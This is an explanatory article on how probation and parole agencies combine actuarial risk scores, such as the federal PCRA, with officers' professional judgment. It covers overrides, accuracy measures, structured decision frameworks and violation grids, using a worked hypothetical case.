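# Safeguards for professional judgment when probation and parole agencies use algorithmic tools

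## How risk scores and other tools enter supervision decisions

Probation is a sentence served in the community instead of in prison, under conditions set by a court. Parole is early release from prison, under conditions usually set by a parole board. US federal courts also impose supervised release, which follows a prison term. Overseeing people in any of these positions is called community supervision. About five million people in the United States were under it in 2020, according to *Tapping Into Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice.

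Probation and parole officers make the same few decisions repeatedly. They set the supervision level, which is how intensively a person is supervised through contacts, drug tests and conditions. The court or the board sets the conditions themselves, such as a curfew, a treatment program or a ban on leaving the district, but officers enforce them day to day and can propose changes. When someone breaks a condition, the officer chooses between a warning, closer supervision, a referral to treatment and a report to the court or board, which may send the person to prison. The report often includes the officer's recommendation. Officers also revisit the supervision level over time. Federal officers write a case plan in the first 30 to 60 days, then review it after six months and every year after that, according to Johnson, Lowenkamp and colleagues in *The Construction and Validation of the Federal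 Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA)*.

For most of the twentieth century, officers made supervision decisions from an interview, the file and their own experience. Two officers could reach very different conclusions from the same interview. Actuarial tools, which use a fixed formula to turn recorded facts about a person into a risk score, were meant to fix that. The score falls into a band, such as low, moderate or high, called the risk level. Ernest Burgess proposed one of the first such tools in 1928, which gave one point for each risk factor and added up the points. Agencies connect the score to supervision through the risk principle, which says that people who are more likely to reoffend should get more intensive intervention and people who are less likely should get less.

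Agencies generally present these tools as support for the officer. On its page *Post Conviction Risk Assessment*, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes the federal tool as helping officers make informed decisions about whom to target, which needs to address and how to deliver treatment. How accurate that description is depends on what happens between the score and the decision. The federal tool is a good one to examine because its developers have published every item and the points assigned to it.

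### From fifteen items to a supervision level

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) for people on probation or supervised release. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers assessed between August 2012 and July 2017 with the version described here. The officer scores 15 predictors. Thirteen are worth zero or one point, prior arrests up to three and age up to two, so the total ranges from 0 to 18. A total of 0 to 5 means low risk (32 percent of people in the study), 6 to 9 low/moderate (38 percent), 10 to 12 moderate (22 percent), and 13 or more high (9 percent).

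Paul, a hypothetical 34-year-old, is starting three years of federal probation for stealing mail. The table uses the item list from Cohen and Bechtel (2017), *Removal of the Non-scored Items from the Post-Conviction Risk Assessment Instrument*. An asterisk marks the items that leave the officer the most room for judgment.

| Item | Possible points | Paul's situation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 0 for none, 1 for one or two, 2 for three to seven, 3 for eight or more | Seven | 2 |
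| Prior violent offense | 0–1 | None | 0 |
| More than one type of past offense | 0–1 | Theft and drug possession | 1 |
| Revocation or arrest during earlier supervision | 0–1 | One arrest | 1 |
| Poor adjustment in an institution | 0–1 | Never in prison | 0 |
| Age at start of supervision | 0 for 41 or over, 1 for 26 to 40, 2 for 25 or under | 34 | 1 |
| No high school diploma, or only an equivalency certificate | 0–1 | Equivalency certificate | 1 |
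| Currently unemployed | 0–1 | Works part time | 0 |
| No good work record over the past 12 months* | 0–1 | Three jobs, with gaps | 1 |
| Current alcohol problem* | 0–1 | Drinks on weekends | 0 |
| Current drug problem* | 0–1 | Some cannabis use this year | 1 |
| Not married | 0–1 | Single | 1 |
| Unstable family situation* | 0–1 | Lives with his sister; they argue | 0 |
| No positive social support* | 0–1 | His sister and a former boss | 0 |
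| Not motivated toward supervision and change* | 0–1 | Calls supervision pointless, but turns up | 0 |
| **Total** | **0–18** | | **9** |

Paul's score puts him at low/moderate risk, one point below moderate. The formula is fixed, but officers score the items using official records, what the person tells them and their own professional judgment, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2011). Paul's factual items come to 7 points. The six items with an asterisk could add up to six more, so in principle his total could fall anywhere from 7 to 13, and his risk level could be low/moderate, moderate or high. The scoring rules narrow that range but don't eliminate it. If the officer had interpreted Paul's remark about supervision as a lack of motivation, Paul would have had 10 points and a moderate risk level.

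The difference in risk between scores of 9 and 10 is smaller than their labels suggest. Cohen and Bechtel examined a year of arrest records for 188,542 people whom officers had scored. Police had arrested 14.2 percent of those with a score of 9 and 17.7 percent of those with a score of 10. The rate rises gradually across the scale, from 1.2 percent at zero to 38.1 percent at the top, so even among people with the highest scores, most went a year without a new arrest. A score describes a group of people with similar records and doesn't show which of them will reoffend. It also forecasts only arrests, because those are what the researchers could count.

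After scoring, the officer makes a second judgment about whether to let the risk level set the supervision level. An override is an officer's decision to assign a higher or lower level than the one the tool gives. Agency rules permit or require policy overrides for named groups, such as people convicted of sex offenses. Officers make discretionary overrides for reasons particular to the case. In the federal system, both kinds need a supervisor's approval.

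The officer uses judgment again when writing the supervision plan. The PCRA output page lists the person's needs, such as drug treatment or work, and any obstacles to meeting them, such as language or transport. The officer must turn that list into appointments and referrals. Suppose Paul misses two drug tests in month four. The officer must decide whether to give a warning or report to the court, which no PCRA item determines, and Paul's file already shows his risk category as "low/moderate". At the next review, the officer rescores the items that can change, and the missed tests may well add points to Paul's score.

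An officer who wants Paul at the moderate level can therefore either override the tool, which leaves a record, or score the motivation item as 1. The second option does not look like a disagreement with the tool and will not appear in a count of overrides. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might manipulate scores in this way if an agency banned overrides altogether.

The tool has changed since 2017. Its successor, PCRA 2.0, adds a separate assessment of the risk of violence, with three categories. It still allows professional judgment in scoring and overrides, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018). The overview also states that the office has not fully examined the use of such tools for other purposes, such as sentencing. This limitation matters when a supervision score is used in a recommendation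 to a judge.

### What the AUC measures

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the tool scored a randomly chosen person who reoffended as higher risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Of six people, two reoffended, and their scores were 11 and 6. The other four did not, and theirs were 2, 5, 7 and 9. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives eight pairs. The person with 11 ranks above all four of the others. The person with 6 ranks above the 2 and the 5 but below the 7 and the 9. The ranking is right in six pairs out of eight, so the AUC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half.)

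For the PCRA, Cohen and Bechtel found an AUC of 0.72 for arrests within a year. Researchers in the field tend to call an AUC of 0.70 or higher good. A score of 0.72 still means that in about 28 of every 100 pairs, the person who was later arrested did not have the higher risk score, again counting ties as half.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Adding five points to everyone's score would not change it, but would move many people up a band and into closer supervision. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that an agency has set its cutoffs in the right place. The AUC can also vary from one place to another, which is why agencies need to validate a tool by checking on local data that its scores match what later happened. When Johnson and colleagues broke down their results by federal district, 17 of the 94 districts had an AUC below 0.70, but the shortfall was statistically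 significant in only three. They listed as a limitation that their scores came from administrative data that predated the tool, and called for a new check once officers had used the PCRA in practice.

### Other kinds of tool

The PCRA is a points-based tool that can be scored by hand. A statistical model also produces a score from recorded facts, but software uses past cases to estimate how much weight each fact should carry. This may improve prediction only slightly. When Cohen and Bechtel fitted such weights to the PCRA's own 15 items, the AUC rose from 0.718 to 0.731, measured on the same people whose records were used to set the weights. Newer projects aim to revise risk levels in real time, including one in Georgia, funded by the National Institute of Justice, that draws on the records of more than 400,000 people.

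Monitoring alerts are messages to the officer triggered by a device or program, for instance when a GPS ankle bracelet enters a forbidden area. Text-generating tools turn recordings and files into written notes or summaries. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Corrections*, a brief from CJTEC, a US consortium that evaluates justice technology, presents automatic transcription as a way to relieve officers of note-taking. Its authors think AI is unlikely to fully replace people in supervision work, at least in the near term.

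In structured professional judgment, the officer rates a fixed list of factors, much like those in Paul's table, and then reaches a conclusion without using a formula.

### Two ways for the arrangement to fail

An officer can adopt the output without thought. If a clerk files another man's arrest under Paul's name, Paul's record will show eight prior arrests, which are worth three points instead of two, and his total of 10 will make him moderate. An officer might catch the mistake by going through the file with him, but not by copying the level across. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when it is wrong. Anchoring is a related effect in which the first figure a person sees influences their later judgment, and it can affect conscientious officers too. Someone who has already read "moderate" may take Paul's missed drug tests as confirmation when they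 otherwise would not have.

An officer can also override a correct score for reasons weaker than those behind the score. Suppose Paul's score of 9 is correct, but the officer moves him up to moderate because he uses drugs and has a long record. The score already counts both facts. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting and found it to be common. More than half of the reasons that federal officers gave for discretionary overrides concerned things that the PCRA already measures, and officers cited substance abuse in a quarter of the overrides that the researchers coded. An officer may believe that one point is too little for a severe addiction, and Cohen and colleagues interpreted many of the written explanations this way. A credible threat by Paul against a named person would be new information, because none of the PCRA's 15 items covers it.

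These failures are hard to detect from outside. An agency can measure the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the officer's final level matches the tool's, but a rate of 95 percent could come from officers who thought each case through and found the tool right or from officers who did not examine the cases at all. The switching rate is more informative. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the officer adopts the tool's answer after seeing it, and an agency can calculate it only if officers commit to their own view first. If an officer judges 100 cases, initially differs from the tool in 20, and changes only 15 of those answers after seeing the tool's, the agreement rate is 95 percent and the switching rate is 75 percent. Even a high switching rate does not prove automation bias, since the tool may have been right in all 15 cases. Checking that requires comparing both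 the officer's initial answers and the tool's with what happened afterward.

Pressing officers to stay close to the score discourages good departures from it as well as bad ones.

Agencies rely on four main measures to preserve officers' judgment and keep it sound. With documented overrides, an officer who departs from the tool's level must record the reasons. Structured steps set out what the officer must consider before making a decision, and in what order. Training covers how to score the items and what a score can and cannot support. In an audit, someone other than the deciding officer reviews scores, overrides and outcomes for errors, and this review often includes validation.

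## The view that the score should stand unless an officer justifies an override

Many agencies treat the tool's risk level as the default. An officer who wants a different level must give a written reason, and a supervisor must agree. Defenders of this arrangement think that a formula predicts at least as well as an unaided person in most cases, and that officers can handle the rest through a small number of documented exceptions.

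### The evidence for starting with a formula

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The clinical method is informal human judgment, sometimes after a discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method is a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Both can use the same facts, including an interviewer's ratings, so the dispute is about how to combine them. A federal officer who rates a person's motivation and then adds up the person's points is using the mechanical method, even though the rating took judgment.

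Meehl had about 20 comparisons in 1954. Decades later he counted 136, of which "not more than 5 percent" favored the clinician, according to a preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The larger count comes from a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, which pooled earlier studies of forecasts about human health and behavior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) found mechanical methods about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies. In roughly half, neither method was clearly ahead. Defenders of the default can accept ties because a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and someone else can check the calculation.

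*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens its case for formulas with the release decisions of Pennsylvania's parole board. Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada, a government department, called the use of unstructured judgments of risk "not a defensible policy" in its summary of a 2006 review by the psychologists Don Andrews, James Bonta and Stephen Wormith.

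The meta-analysis compares a person working alone with a formula working alone. An officer who accepts the score in nine cases and changes it in the tenth is combining the two, a difference that Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in their 2020 study of federal overrides. Meehl's evidence is a good reason to start from the score, but it doesn't establish how many overrides to allow or in which cases.

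### The broken leg

An agency has to put everyone at some supervision level, and over thousands of people it will make fewer mistakes by going with the group's rate, unless an officer knows something that sets a person apart from the group. This is a practical answer to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected in the 1940s to applying group rates to individuals. In a passage Meehl quoted in his book, Allport argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

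Meehl gave an example of that kind of knowledge. An equation puts the chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight at 90 percent. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared among the cases used to build it.

The broken leg is certain, missing from the formula, and nearly decisive, and few facts about people on probation meet all three conditions. Suppose a formula sorts people into likely and unlikely reoffenders and gets 70 of every 100 right. An officer reverses its answer in 10 of the 100. Each reversal either fixes a mistake or creates one, so the officer improves on the formula only if it was wrong about more than five of those ten people. The formula is wrong about 30 percent of people overall, so the officer has to pick out a group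 for whom it is wrong more than half the time. That is easy with a fact like the broken leg, but probably not with a general feeling that Paul is heading for trouble.

That sum treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone who thinks a missed assault is much worse than six months of unnecessary appointments will tolerate more mistaken upward overrides, and much of the disagreement about policy overrides comes from how people weigh these two mistakes.

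Andrews and Bonta's risk-need-responsivity model, which the federal probation system has adopted, gave exceptions a formal place in corrections. It combines the risk principle with two others, that agencies should work on the needs that drive offending and that they should fit treatment to how the person learns. It also includes a principle of professional discretion, or professional override, which lets practitioners depart from the other principles for stated reasons. The usual justification, as Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten put it in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), is that "actuarial scores cannot always capture the unique characteristics of individuals". This allows more exceptions than Meehl's example does, because an unusual characteristic can be real and relevant but much less decisive than a broken leg, and the practitioner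 need only give a reason.

### From score to approved override

An override for Paul, whose 9 points put him at low/moderate risk, would go roughly like this:

1. The officer finishes scoring. The score comes first so that the override is a change to a known starting point.
2. The officer proposes another level. Police have told her that Paul sent a former coworker several messages threatening to hurt him, and she wants Paul at the high level.
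3. She writes down the reason: what Paul sent, how she knows, and why the score leaves it out. "Long criminal record" would not do, because the score already counts it.
4. Her supervisor reviews the request. A good supervisor will ask whether she has seen the messages herself and whether the moderate level would be enough.
5. The agency records both levels, the reason and the approval. If the file kept only the final level, nobody could later work out whether the override had been an improvement.
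6. At the next reassessment, the officer scores Paul again and decides whether the threat still justifies the higher level. Without this step, a bad month could keep him under close supervision for three years.

The written reason is supposed to make officers think and give the supervisor something to examine. Experiments can test whether it improves officers' decisions.

The federal rules are in the *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, the federal courts' internal manual. A local comparison is the *1.16 LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019) of the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department in California. The county uses the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a tool by Andrews, Bonta and Wormith.

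| | Federal probation | San Luis Obispo County |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The officer believes the PCRA has understated or overstated the risk of reoffending | A review of all pertinent information indicates a need for more or less supervision |
| Permitted grounds | Membership of one of four policy groups, or any other reason with a comprehensive justification | Seven listed grounds, including safety, mental health, information from police or treatment providers, and a victim who still lives with the person and faces threats; officers may use others |
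| Whole groups | People convicted of sex offenses, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with extensive records | The ground for serious offenses does not extend to whole categories, such as sex offenses |
| Approval | A supervisor must review and approve every override | A supervisor approves and records the supporting factors, or refuses and gives reasons by email |
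| Duration | Officers reconsider the level at later reviews | Temporary overrides last at most 90 days; standard ones have no fixed end |
| Frequency | "Relatively rare", with no number | No limit |

A federal officer is supposed to override the score when the tool's risk estimate is wrong, but a county officer can accept the score and still ask for a higher level of supervision because, say, the person is suicidal and needs frequent contact. The county's approach seems to reflect more accurately what supervision is for, but it makes overrides harder to evaluate. If the officer never expected a new crime, the absence of one doesn't show that the override was a mistake.

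Federal officers don't always keep to the narrower grounds for an override. For their 2016 article, Cohen and colleagues examined 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013 and sorted the written reasons for discretionary overrides. Officers cited location monitoring in 13 percent of these overrides and financial penalties, such as unpaid fines, in 10 percent. Both create work for officers, and the researchers suspected that workload drove these decisions more than concern about reoffending did.

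One weakness in the county's list is the ground that a person's unchangeable risk factors remain high while the changeable ones have improved. The LS/CMI measures both kinds, so a fresh assessment should already give a lower score to someone whose circumstances have improved. An officer who then asks for a further reduction on this ground is counting the improvement twice. A supervisor would catch this by asking whether the score already reflects the reason for each request, but the procedure doesn't require supervisors to ask.

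It does have two good features that other agencies could easily copy. A supervisor who refuses a request must explain why, so the officer learns what counts as a sufficient reason. The 90-day override also expires on a date set in the case management system, when the officer must return the person to the original level, reassess, or seek a permanent change. A temporary override suits a crisis or a suspicion that the officer needs time to check. If the coworker moves away and Paul's messages stop, he returns to his old level unless someone makes a new case for changing it.

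Officers can also record overrides under the wrong category. Federal officers filed 3,121 of the overrides in the 2016 study as discretionary, but for 45 percent of these they wrote down a policy reason, such as a sex offense conviction. The researchers moved these to the right category before counting. Using the original labels would have overstated the number of discretionary overrides by about 80 percent.

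### Should whole groups get an override?

People who agree that the score should be the default still disagree about policy overrides, mainly over the federal rule for people convicted of sex offenses. The policy recommends placing them at the highest supervision level at first, while the officer investigates their history and the danger they may pose. In the 2016 study, 77 percent of people whose main conviction was a sex offense received some kind of override. More than 80 percent of the low-risk people who received a sex-offense override went straight to the highest level.

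The PCRA forecasts arrests of any kind, and someone who is unlikely to be arrested can still pose a small risk of committing a very serious crime. An agency may reasonably choose to supervise too closely rather than miss such a crime, at least until the officer knows the person better.

But a policy override of this kind is another formula, with one item and a weight that nobody estimated from data. It differs from Meehl's broken-leg case because sex offense convictions are common enough to study, and an officer needs no particular knowledge of the person to apply the rule. Anyone who takes Meehl's argument seriously should want to test that formula like any other, and the studies so far have mostly found that overrides make predictions worse.

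An agency worried about sexual reoffending has better options, such as a tool built to predict it. *Guidelines for Post-Sentencing Risk Assessment* (Bucklen, Duwe and Taxman, National Institute of Justice, 2021) describes a study in which Minnesota's own tool for predicting sexual reoffending outperformed the widely used Static-99R on Minnesota cases. The agency can also set lower cutoffs on such a tool, so that more people get close supervision. The guidelines treat the balance between missed reoffenders and false alarms as a policy decision that no statistical method can make. Setting a cutoff makes that decision openly and still lets the agency distinguish between people within the group. San Luis Obispo's rule allows such distinctions, since an officer can act on the seriousness of one person's offense but cannot use the same ground for everyone with that type of conviction.

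A blanket rule is easiest to justify in the first weeks of supervision, when the officer knows little about the person. A time limit like the county's 90 days would keep the rule for that period without leaving low-risk people at the highest level indefinitely.

### Should agencies cap the rate?

The phrase "relatively rare" leaves the override rate unspecified. Officers used overrides for 9.4 percent of people in the 2016 federal study and 10.6 percent in the larger one from 2020. Cohen and colleagues list studies elsewhere with rates as low as 6.5 percent, in a sample of Canadian adults. The highest rate they list is 74 percent, among Canadian youths who had committed sexual offenses, and at that rate the score is effectively no longer the default.

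A supervisor who sees override requests one at a time may find each plausible and not notice that a third of the caseload has moved to a higher level. A cap on overrides would prevent this. It would also force officers to choose their strongest cases, which is consistent with Meehl's argument, since "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify departing from a statistical prediction, are rare by definition.

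Genuine exceptions don't arrive evenly, so a fixed cap on overrides will sometimes block justified ones. Suppose an officer completes 50 assessments a year and may override 10 percent of them, or five, and each person has a 10 percent chance of being a genuine exception. By chance alone, the officer will meet six or more exceptions in nearly four years out of ten. Under the cap, the sixth person will be left at the wrong level only because five others came first that year. An officer who specializes in sex offense cases would exceed the cap just by following federal policy.

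Caps on overrides also give officers a reason to adjust the score instead. An officer who has used up her overrides can still move Paul to moderate by changing how she scores the motivation item, and the agency's override rate would still look good.

An override rate is more useful as a signal to look closer. Across several thousand assessments, chance matters much less, and a rate that doubles in a year probably means something has changed in the caseload, the tool or the office. A supervisor can then read the reasons officers gave for their overrides. If officers keep citing the same fact and it predicts reoffending, the agency should add it to the tool. If they are overriding because of factors the score already counts, they need feedback. The agency should count policy overrides separately, because they reflect its rules more than officers' judgment.

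### Should agencies abolish overrides?

Some writers would go further and allow no exceptions. Cohen and colleagues, who call the override an "escape hatch", cite Grove and Meehl among the works that support purely actuarial decisions. The argument is that if people are worse than formulas at combining information, they are unlikely to be good at spotting when the formula has failed. Other researchers, such as Stephen Gottfredson and Laura Moriarty, have instead argued for using officers' judgment alongside the score where it adds something.

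If overrides were abolished, Paul's officer would have to leave him at low/moderate supervision even after reading the threats. She could still warn the coworker or report Paul to the court, but the agency would knowingly be using the wrong supervision level. Her judgment would also still be part of the scoring.

Bucklen, Duwe and Taxman concentrate on that second problem. Bucklen and Duwe direct research for the prison systems of Pennsylvania and Minnesota, and Taxman is a criminologist at George Mason University. Their guidelines set no rule or cap on overrides, although they plainly favor the formula. They criticize professional judgment for its subjectivity and for "the lack of methods to bound that subjectivity". They want software to fill in as many items as possible from existing records, so that two officers can't score the same person differently.

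Their main evidence comes from the MnSTARR, a tool that Duwe developed for Minnesota's prisons. Bucklen and colleagues report a study by Duwe and Michael Rocque that compared scores entered by staff with scores calculated automatically. The staff were quite consistent, with agreement ranging from 0.81 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the automated scores predicted reoffending significantly better. The predictions also got worse as disagreement among staff increased. It would be good to see the result repeated by researchers who hadn't built the tool.

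Automation also saved a lot of staff time. Staff needed an average of 35 minutes to score one person by hand, and had assessed only 52 percent of the people released in 2014. An automated version introduced in 2016 produced 41,253 assessments in its first year, which would have taken staff more than 24,000 hours by hand. Where an agency can't automate, the guidelines recommend testing how consistently its staff score the same cases, and they classify agreement below 0.75 as poor. They also recommend revalidating every tool at least once every five years.

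"The Future Is Now", by the same three authors, returned to standards for these tools in the December 2025 *Perspectives*, the journal of the American Probation and Parole Association. Jenkins (2026) cites the article in *How AI Influences Community Supervision Practices* when describing how automated systems assign people to levels that determine how often they report and take drug tests. Jenkins worries that AI will "quietly narrow" these decisions, though he doesn't expect it to take them over.

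With automated scoring, officers could no longer use the motivation item to influence the score. Software can pull arrests and ages from a database, but no database reliably records whether Paul's sister is a good influence or whether he means what he says about supervision. If an agency drops such items to automate scoring, the score may well become more accurate on average, as it did in Minnesota, while leaving out more of what an officer knows about the person. The override would then become more important, because it would be the officer's only way to bring that knowledge into the supervision level.

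## The view that officers should judge first, following set steps

Some psychologists want officers to use their judgment from the start, in a structured way. Officers would work through the same list of questions in every case, record an answer to each, and base the decision on those answers. An override, by contrast, lets an officer use what she knows about a person only after the tool has produced an answer, and only to object to it.

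People who hold this view can accept much of Meehl's case against unaided judgment. They blame its poor record on disorganization. Two officers ask different questions, notice different facts and weigh the same fact differently. With a fixed list, both officers ask the same questions, and their written reasons show how much weight each gave to the answers.

Judging first also offers some protection against anchoring, because an officer who has already thought about Paul's job, drug use and home life can compare the label "low/moderate" with her own view.

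### Rating factors without adding them up

In structured professional judgment, an officer rates a person on factors that past studies have linked to reoffending, using a manual that explains how to rate each one. She then considers how the factors fit together in that person's case and reaches a conclusion.

Ralph Serin, a psychologist at Carleton University in Canada, designed a version for responding to violations, called the Community Supervision Decision-Making Framework. *Preliminary Validation of the Community Supervision Decision-Making Framework* (Rieger, Woodward and Serin, 2022) describes its eight factors. The table applies them to Paul, who has missed two drug tests in his fourth month.

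| Factor | Mitigating | Neutral | Problematic | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The violation | Not an option | Minor | Serious and related to past crimes | Two missed tests: neutral |
| Risk level | Low | Moderate | High | Low/moderate: neutral |
| Response to supervision | Successful completion | Minor violations | Frequent failure | One arrest, years ago: neutral |
| Time under supervision | Over 24 months | 6 to 24 months | Under 6 months | Month four: problematic |
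| Acute risks, which can change within hours or days | None | Unlike his past pattern | Like his past pattern | Short of money, as before his last theft: problematic |
| Strengths | Good social ties and a law-abiding identity | Any strength | None | His sister and a part-time job: neutral |
| Change of identity | Accepts responsibility, plans ahead | Ambivalent, few goals | Deflects blame, sees benefits in crime | Calls supervision pointless, but turns up: neutral |
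| Imminent risk of a new crime | Unlikely | Uncertain | Likely | Uncertain: neutral |

The officer looks for what connects these ratings instead of adding them up. In Paul's case, the connection is probably money. His employer cut his hours, he took odd jobs at short notice, and the jobs clashed with his tests. She moves the tests to evenings, refers him to an employment service and doesn't report him to the court. Another officer could give the same eight ratings and impose a curfew, because the framework doesn't yet have rules for choosing a response based on the ratings.

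Structured judgment differs from an actuarial tool with an override in two ways. The PCRA gives one point for a current drug problem, whoever has it, while an officer using structured judgment can treat drugs as the cause of one man's thefts and as a side issue for another. She also has to give reasons in every case, whereas an officer using an actuarial tool has to explain only her overrides. This makes it harder to accept a result without thinking, but the agency has no override rate to monitor.

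The evidence for this framework is thin. Rieger and colleagues applied it to the files of 58 Canadian men, half of whom had reoffended violently. They converted the ratings to numbers and added them up, and the total scored 0.72 on a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for timing. But they rated the violation itself from the outcome, giving "problematic" to every man who reoffended violently and to nobody else, so one-eighth of the total came from the outcome it was meant to predict. The same researcher rated the other factors and presumably knew how each case had ended. The pilot also didn't test officers' judgment, because it used only the sum of the ratings, which is a formula.

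A larger study better supports the idea that officers should look at acute risks. Lowenkamp, Johnson and colleagues had 47 federal officers review old case files and rate seven such factors month by month. In the 597 usable cases, anger, access to victims and negative mood predicted arrest for a violent crime. Once the acute factors were in the model, a classifier based largely on the PCRA score and criminal history did not. That comparison puts the score at a disadvantage, because the researchers had deliberately matched violent and nonviolent cases on it. Still, a PCRA score that an officer updates once a year can't reflect anger that began last week.

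### Serin's framework for parole boards

Serin's older and better-known protocol, the Structured Decision-Making Framework, is for parole boards deciding whom to release. When the Parole Board of Canada approached him in 2004, the law required its members to balance public safety with rehabilitation, and they had a long list of factors with no guidance on which mattered most. *Summary of the Structured Parole Decision Making Framework (SPDMF)* (Serin, 2018) describes the framework he built for them.

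Members begin with a statistical risk estimate from whatever validated tool suits the person. They then rate seven domains as aggravating, mitigating or having no impact, compared with other people in prison:

- **Criminal history:** whether the crimes have become more serious or more frequent.
- **Ability to control behavior:** substance abuse, impulsiveness and poor problem solving.
- **Programming:** whether the person has had treatment of the right kind and amount.
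- **Institutional behavior:** misconduct in prison.
- **Offender change:** evidence that the person has changed since the crime.
- **Release plan:** housing, work, support and access to potential victims.
- **Case-specific factors:** anything important that the other domains miss.

If reports conflict, for example because a psychologist's assessment is more optimistic than the risk tool's estimate, members must acknowledge both and explain which they preferred. Finally, they weigh the ratings together with the risk estimate, decide, and write down why.

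Suppose two men are serving five years for robbery and have the same risk estimate. One finished a drug program and has a job waiting near his parents. The other refused treatment and plans to move in with the friend who drove the getaway car. A board using the framework could release the first and refuse the second, and explain why in its written reasons, whereas a strict cutoff on the score would lead to the same decision for both.

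Members do not quite judge first under this approach, because they start with the score and rate all seven domains with that number already in mind. Serin recommends using the risk estimate as an anchor, citing Grove and Meehl.

The Parole Board of Canada's *Conditional Release Decision-Making* (2024) still directs members to use the framework, and Serin listed seven US states that had adopted it by 2018. Parole board members in England and Wales follow their own similar sequence, which the Parole Board's *Decision Making Framework Guidance* (2023) divides into past offending, evidence of change and how manageable the risk would be.

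To test the framework, students in Serin's laboratory read case files up to the date of the board's decision, without knowing what the board had decided or what happened next. They worked out what the framework would have recommended, then compared it with the board's decision and the outcome. Across several samples, the framework was right about 4 to 6 percent more often than the board. Most of the gain came from people the board had refused who did well when they were eventually released. But some of them may have done well because of the extra time or treatment, in which case the refusal wasn't a mistake.

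Serin also reports a 40 percent improvement on 42 notorious cases in which someone on parole had committed a violent crime. This is weak evidence for the method because the sample included only cases where the board had granted parole and a violent crime followed. Any method that refused parole more often would have looked better on those cases.

The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, arranged small validation exercises with parole boards in Ohio, Connecticut and Kansas, and described the results as preliminary and promising. Connecticut then compared results before and after its board adopted the framework. Revocations involving a new offense fell by 16 percentage points, or 72 percent, which implies a drop from about 22 percent to 6. That is a large drop for a form with seven ratings, and without a comparison group, it's impossible to say how much came from the framework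 and how much from changes in who got parole or how officers enforced it.

Serin or his coauthors produced all of these evaluations. More important for choosing between the two views, the evaluations compared the framework with the boards' own decisions but not with the risk score used alone, which is the comparison someone who favors a default would want to see.

### Grids that match a response to a violation

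Many agencies structure violation decisions more tightly by using a grid. The officer looks up the recommended response based on the person's risk level and the seriousness of the violation. Supporters hope that similar violations will get similar responses and that fewer people will go to prison for minor ones.

Ohio introduced a grid in July 2005 for people supervised after prison. Low-severity violations include missed appointments, curfew breaches and drug use, and high-severity ones include absconding, contacting a victim and moving without permission (Martin, 2008, *Examining the Impact of Ohio's Progressive Sanction Grid*). The grid also counts previous incidents, so responses escalate. Threats, weapons and sex offender violations fall outside it. The simplified grid below is invented but follows the same pattern. "Local" means a sanction that the officer's own office can impose, "warning"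 means a formal appearance before a senior official, and "hearing" means a revocation hearing, which can end in prison.

| Risk level | Severity | 1st incident | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or low/moderate | Low | Local | Local | Local | Warning |
| Low or low/moderate | High | Local | Local | Warning | Hearing |
| Moderate | Low | Local | Local | Warning | Hearing |
| Moderate | High | Local | Warning | Hearing | Hearing |
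| High | Low | Local | Warning | Hearing | Hearing |
| High | High | Warning | Hearing | Hearing | Hearing |

Paul's missed tests are a low-severity first incident, so he gets a local sanction. The officer chooses which one, perhaps a reprimand or a treatment referral. In month six he tests positive for cannabis and gets another local sanction. In month eight he moves out of his sister's apartment without telling anyone. This is his third incident and its severity is high, so he gets a warning.

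Two small differences could have sent him to a hearing instead. If the clerk's misfiled arrest had put him at moderate risk, the third high-severity incident would have meant a hearing. So would counting the two missed tests as separate incidents, because the move would then have been his fourth. A grid is less precise than it looks, because any error in the risk score can affect the result, and so can the way officers count incidents.

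In Ohio, officers sought hearings for 19 percent of violations before the grid and 8 percent afterward. The share of hearings that ended in a return to prison rose from under 70 percent to nearly 90 percent, which fits the aim of saving hearings for serious cases. Martin worked for the department that ran the grid, but researchers at the University of Cincinnati checked the findings on an overlapping sample and also found fewer hearings.

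The gain in consistency was smaller. Steiner, Travis and colleagues (2011), in *Short-Term Effects of Sanctioning Reform on Parole Officers' Revocation Decisions*, examined 3,291 violations by 1,222 people and found only modest increases in uniformity. Officers' decisions had shown little disparity between groups before the grid, so it had little disparity to reduce.

Martin matched 522 people from each period and found that the grid had no significant effect on new felonies in the first year. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of program evaluations, therefore rates the grid "Ineffective". That label is a bit harsh, because if an agency can more than halve its use of hearings with no detectable rise in felonies, it has spared some people prison and saved money.

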